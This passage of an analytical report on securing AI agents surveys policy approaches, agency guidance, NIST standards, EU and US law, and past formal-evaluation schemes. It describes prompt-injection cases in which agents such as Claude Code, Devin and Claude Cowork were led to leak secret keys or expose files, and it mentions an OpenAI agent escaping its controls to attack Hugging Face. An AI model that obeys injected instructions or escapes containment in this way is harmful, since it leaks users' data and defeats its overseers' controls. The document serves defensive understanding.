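| Secure information flow | Sensitive information does not reach untrusted places, even indirectly | 11 |
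| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread a prompt, set a policy too loosely or write faulty code | 2 |

One of the attacks, on Claude Code, shows how a single exception can defeat a sensible rule. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup can carry information to whoever controls the name. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent leak a secret key through a command that seemed harmless.

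In another attack, a malicious website got the programming agent Devin to start a web server that exposed its files. Devin then used a tool meant for testing to make the server public. A least-privilege policy would have withheld that tool, because a task that does not involve publishing anything does not need it.

All eleven attacks violated the principle of secure information flow, which supports the case for information-flow control. But the attacks are not a random sample, since ten of them come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. Classifying the attacks also involves judgement. For an attack on the code editor Cursor, the paper's discussion lists two more violated principles than its table does. The analysis shows that familiar principles can explain these attacks after the event, but not what share of future attacks they would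 stop.

The hardest part is writing the policy. A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. Software could wipe the agent's memory and start again, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned. If the software keeps the memory, it has to work out the new permissions while untrusted text is already in the model's input.

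*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes automatically translating the user's words into formal rules. The translation would be correct if the rules allowed exactly the actions that the user's words allow. Nobody can check this completely, because ordinary language is ambiguous ("sensitive data", for example, has no fixed meaning). Any automatic check of the translation would therefore be probabilistic. Even if the software guaranteed that the agent obeyed the rules, there would be only measured evidence that the rules matched the user's words.

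The middle position avoids much of this difficulty by reserving proof for rules that stay the same whatever the user asks. For example, the rule "No bank details leave the company without an approval" does not need translating again for every task. The company still has to decide carefully what counts as bank details and as an approval, but it can do that once.

Some critics expect capable agents to break out of whatever contains them, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. The paper attributes that escape to controls that did not cover every route to the internet. This explanation fits the facts, but a similar one could be given after any escape. A better argument is that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can read the rules and test them against a specification, and removing a permission while leaving everything else unchanged cannot allow a previously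 forbidden action. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. SecAlign's extra training, for example, made an agent worse at flagging suspicious content.

### The Rule of Two

Few companies have the staff to write formal policies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler rule, inspired partly by the lethal trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

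- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To limit C, the developer can allow the assistant to write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might research a question on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Dongol's fence similarly withdraws tools before an injection can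 use them to leak a secret.

Critics objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can do harm without private data, for example by deleting things. Meta replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that do not matter. It also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". One of the rule's authors described it as a minimum bar for preventing the most serious results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. Meta also warns in its post that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers.

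The reference to a session leaves a gap, because an agent's memory can carry hostile text from a session with A and C into a later one with B and C, much as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory. The developer therefore has to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input.

Supervision is the other weak point. The office assistant needs all three properties to follow its standing instruction to deal with routine requests, so under the rule a person would have to approve its actions. Anthropic's study of professional testers gives little reason to rely on that approval. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it, and acknowledges that human approval is poorly suited to agents that work in the background. It hopes that other AI models will eventually do the supervising. Those models might be more reliable than a person, but they would still provide no guarantee.

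### Strict rules with probabilistic enforcement

Anthropic attempts this kind of supervision with hard denies, which are actions that auto mode's classifier is supposed never to approve. Organisations can add their own, and these apply even when a user asks for the forbidden action.

Because a model still enforces these rules, auto mode does not eliminate risk, as Anthropic acknowledges. A firewall that allows outgoing connections only to listed addresses applies its list without error, but unlike the model, it does not check what the agent is sending. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork exploited this gap.

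The firewall limits where traffic can go, and the classifier looks for harmful uses of the routes it leaves open. When a company says an action is forbidden, its customers should ask whether code or a model enforces the ban, because only code can support a proof.

### What security agencies recommend

Official advice mostly assumes that models will remain open to manipulation. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubted that prompt injection would ever go away and suggested a simple way to limit it. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot look up an employee's bank details, so the office assistant should lose that ability while it reads a stranger's email. This strict rule needs no judgement about whether the email is honest, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a legitimate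 request from an outside travel agency.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which became common after programmers had built databases into much of the web. Safer defaults spread only after about a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with language models, but without a complete fix.

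Six agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand went further in May 2026. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An AI office assistant with access to bank details would fall outside that advice however well it resisted attacks. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or eliminating the task may carry less risk.

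One of their scenarios shows why they emphasize access. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. Other agents come to trust what it does. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Better resistance to injected text might not have helped, but narrower permissions would have limited the loss.

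The advice is not entirely consistent. The agencies tell organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but also recommend that high-stakes actions require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. They may intend this as a safeguard against agents drifting into riskier work, which they also warn about. They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are sensitive and not low-risk. Agreement among several agents adds little if they run on the same model and are misled by the same false information.

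In a notice to subscribers, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, summarised the guidance as recommending limits on agents' autonomy and access, layered defences and continuous monitoring. The notice leaves out the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so an organisation that read only the notice could miss the strictest recommendation.

The companies that build the models are more permissive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, agrees that security should not rely on detecting attacks. It recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no text can override, and cites CaMeL as a design with deterministic guarantees. But it says that such controls alone may not balance security with usefulness, and recommends adding classifiers and other probabilistic defences. It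 says that a ban on combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta may help in higher-risk uses, and lets the organisation that deploys the agent decide how to balance usefulness and security.

The Frontier Model Forum is also more sceptical about human approval than the agencies are. It recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people may click through requests and that some forms of approval can create an illusion of oversight. When many agents work in parallel, nobody can review every output. One alternative it raises is to grant a permission only for the task that needs it and withdraw it immediately afterwards. This suits occasional tasks better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from each day's email, because the user would have to grant the same permission every time.

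Under the agencies' advice, the company would not give the office assistant access to personnel records, while under the Forum's it could do so if it thought the benefits justified the remaining risk. The agencies' advice is easier to apply and harder to find excuses to ignore. The Forum's fits the expected-loss calculation better, but it depends on companies estimating rare losses well and caring about harm to other people.

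### NIST's voluntary standards

American standards for agents are at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register asking for information about how to measure and improve agents' security. The following month, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity.

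In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Knowing who sent a request does not settle whether the sender was entitled to make it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies this distinction to agents, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

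In November, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this time focusing on attacks against agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It is meant to give future standards a common vocabulary, so it comes before any decision about how secure an agent must be.

Voluntary guidelines can still become binding in practice. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on agents may influence what customers demand from suppliers, and perhaps what regulators expect in supervised industries, as NIST's earlier guidance on AI risk has. Such guidelines could matter even more in court, because American law often requires companies to have reasonable security without defining what that involves.

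### "Appropriate" robustness in the EU AI Act

Laws that apply to agents use several different tests, none of them written for a weakness that can't be fixed. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The office assistant would probably not be high-risk while it dealt with travel refunds, but software that ranks job applicants is, so the article covers attacks like the CV with a hidden instruction.

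Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, include ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

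An agent with a known weakness that cannot be fixed is therefore not automatically illegal. The provider of a CV-screening agent could accept that some prompt injections will succeed, show that it had tested for them and limited their effects, and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. That argument would be much weaker if the agent could reject applicants without human review. The word "appropriate" makes the standard stricter as the stakes rise, as the middle position recommends, but the provider is the first to judge whether its own product meets it.

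The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The original date may no longer apply, so providers should check the current text of the Act.

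### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities" in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sounds much stricter. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including online services that a product depends on, and requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this might seem to ban nearly every agent, because it is widely known in the industry that language models are open to prompt injection.

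That reading is probably wrong. The requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's own assessment of the product's cybersecurity risks, and the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. If an injection can fool the model but code prevents it from doing anything harmful, the manufacturer can argue that the weakness is not exploitable in that product. But the manufacturer would have trouble justifying a release that it knew let an agent upload files to a stranger's account, because that is a specific flaw with a specific repair.

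On this interpretation, the Act encourages manufacturers to put deterministic controls around their models. A manufacturer that relied only on the model's resistance to attack would have to argue that an adversary could not effectively use an attack that succeeds, for example, 2% of the time, which is difficult when the adversary can send 1,000 emails. But the interpretation is untested, because the requirement does not apply until 11 December 2027. No court has yet had to decide whether a general weakness of language models counts as a known vulnerability of each product that contains one.

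The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available. The word "mitigating" matters for agents because it covers problems that the manufacturer can reduce but not remove.

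### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on how secure software must be. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead treats poor data security as an unfair business practice. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power to bring such cases in 2015, when the hotel company Wyndham challenged it. Several states have their own rules. California, for example, requires businesses to protect personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices" suited to the nature of the information.

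Courts have long judged reasonableness by something like the expected-loss calculation. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it fails to take precautions when

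*B* < *P* × *L*.

In the bank-details example, *B* is $5 and *P* × *L* is $100, so a company that sent the details automatically would look careless, while one that let its assistant accept meetings would not. Courts do not usually put figures into the formula, and they would have the same problems as anyone else with rare and enormous losses.

Under this test, the lack of a complete fix helps a company only a little. The company cannot be at fault for not installing a fix that does not exist, but after so many public warnings it can hardly claim the attack was unforeseeable. A court could also ask why the company gave the agent access to records when a cheap restriction would have prevented the loss.

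An older case suggests that following common practice is no defence either. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners had not adopted radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available devices. A company could therefore struggle to defend a badly protected agent by showing that the same emails fool its competitors' agents or its own clerks.

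Under a "reasonable" security standard, a company may not learn what is required until after a breach. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do. Detailed guidelines from a body such as NIST could make the standard more specific, even if they were voluntary.

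### When governments required proof

Governments have occasionally demanded mathematical evidence of security. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which graded computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest.

A1, the highest grade, required the same security functions as B3, the grade below, but different evidence. The developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove it consistent. The developer then had to write a formal specification of the system's design and show that it agreed with the model, by proof where the available tools allowed it. A less formal argument connected the specification to the code. The developer also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are hidden ways for information to leak. The product had to be protected from tampering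 on its way to the customer. A1 did not require a proof about the code itself, so seL4's later proof goes further.

Only a handful of products reached A1, including Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, and network components from Boeing and Gemini Computers. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a secure system for its VAX computers, aiming for the same grade. It cancelled the project in 1990, when the system was already working at test sites, because too few customers were likely to buy it.

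These numbers are small more because of economics than because proof was impossible. The work took years, during which ordinary computers became faster and gained features that customers wanted. Developers had to repeat some of the evaluation after any significant change to an evaluated system, which gave them a reason not to improve it. American export controls reduced the market further. Government departments that had asked for highly secure systems often bought cheaper ones with lower grades.

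The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has seven levels of assurance. Level 7, the highest, requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal description of the design and proof that the two correspond, along with extensive testing. Most certified products stop at level 4 or below. Since 2014 the countries in the scheme have generally recognised each other's certificates only up to level 2, except for certain agreed types of product. A manufacturer who pays for a higher level may therefore gain little abroad.

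The products that did reach the top tend to be small. Several are data diodes, which let information travel in one direction only, so a military network, for example, can receive files without letting anything out. A diode's main security property can be stated in one sentence, and its design hardly changes from year to year. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system used in military aircraft, reached level 6 in 2008. It is more complicated than a diode but much simpler than the software on an office computer.

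An A1-style evaluation of a whole agent would face all the old problems, because developers replace their models every few months and nobody can write a formal specification of what a model should do with every email. The code that checks the approvals system before releasing bank details is much closer to a data diode. It is small and enforces a short rule, and a proof about it needs no assumptions about the model, so the company could install a new model without repeating the proof.
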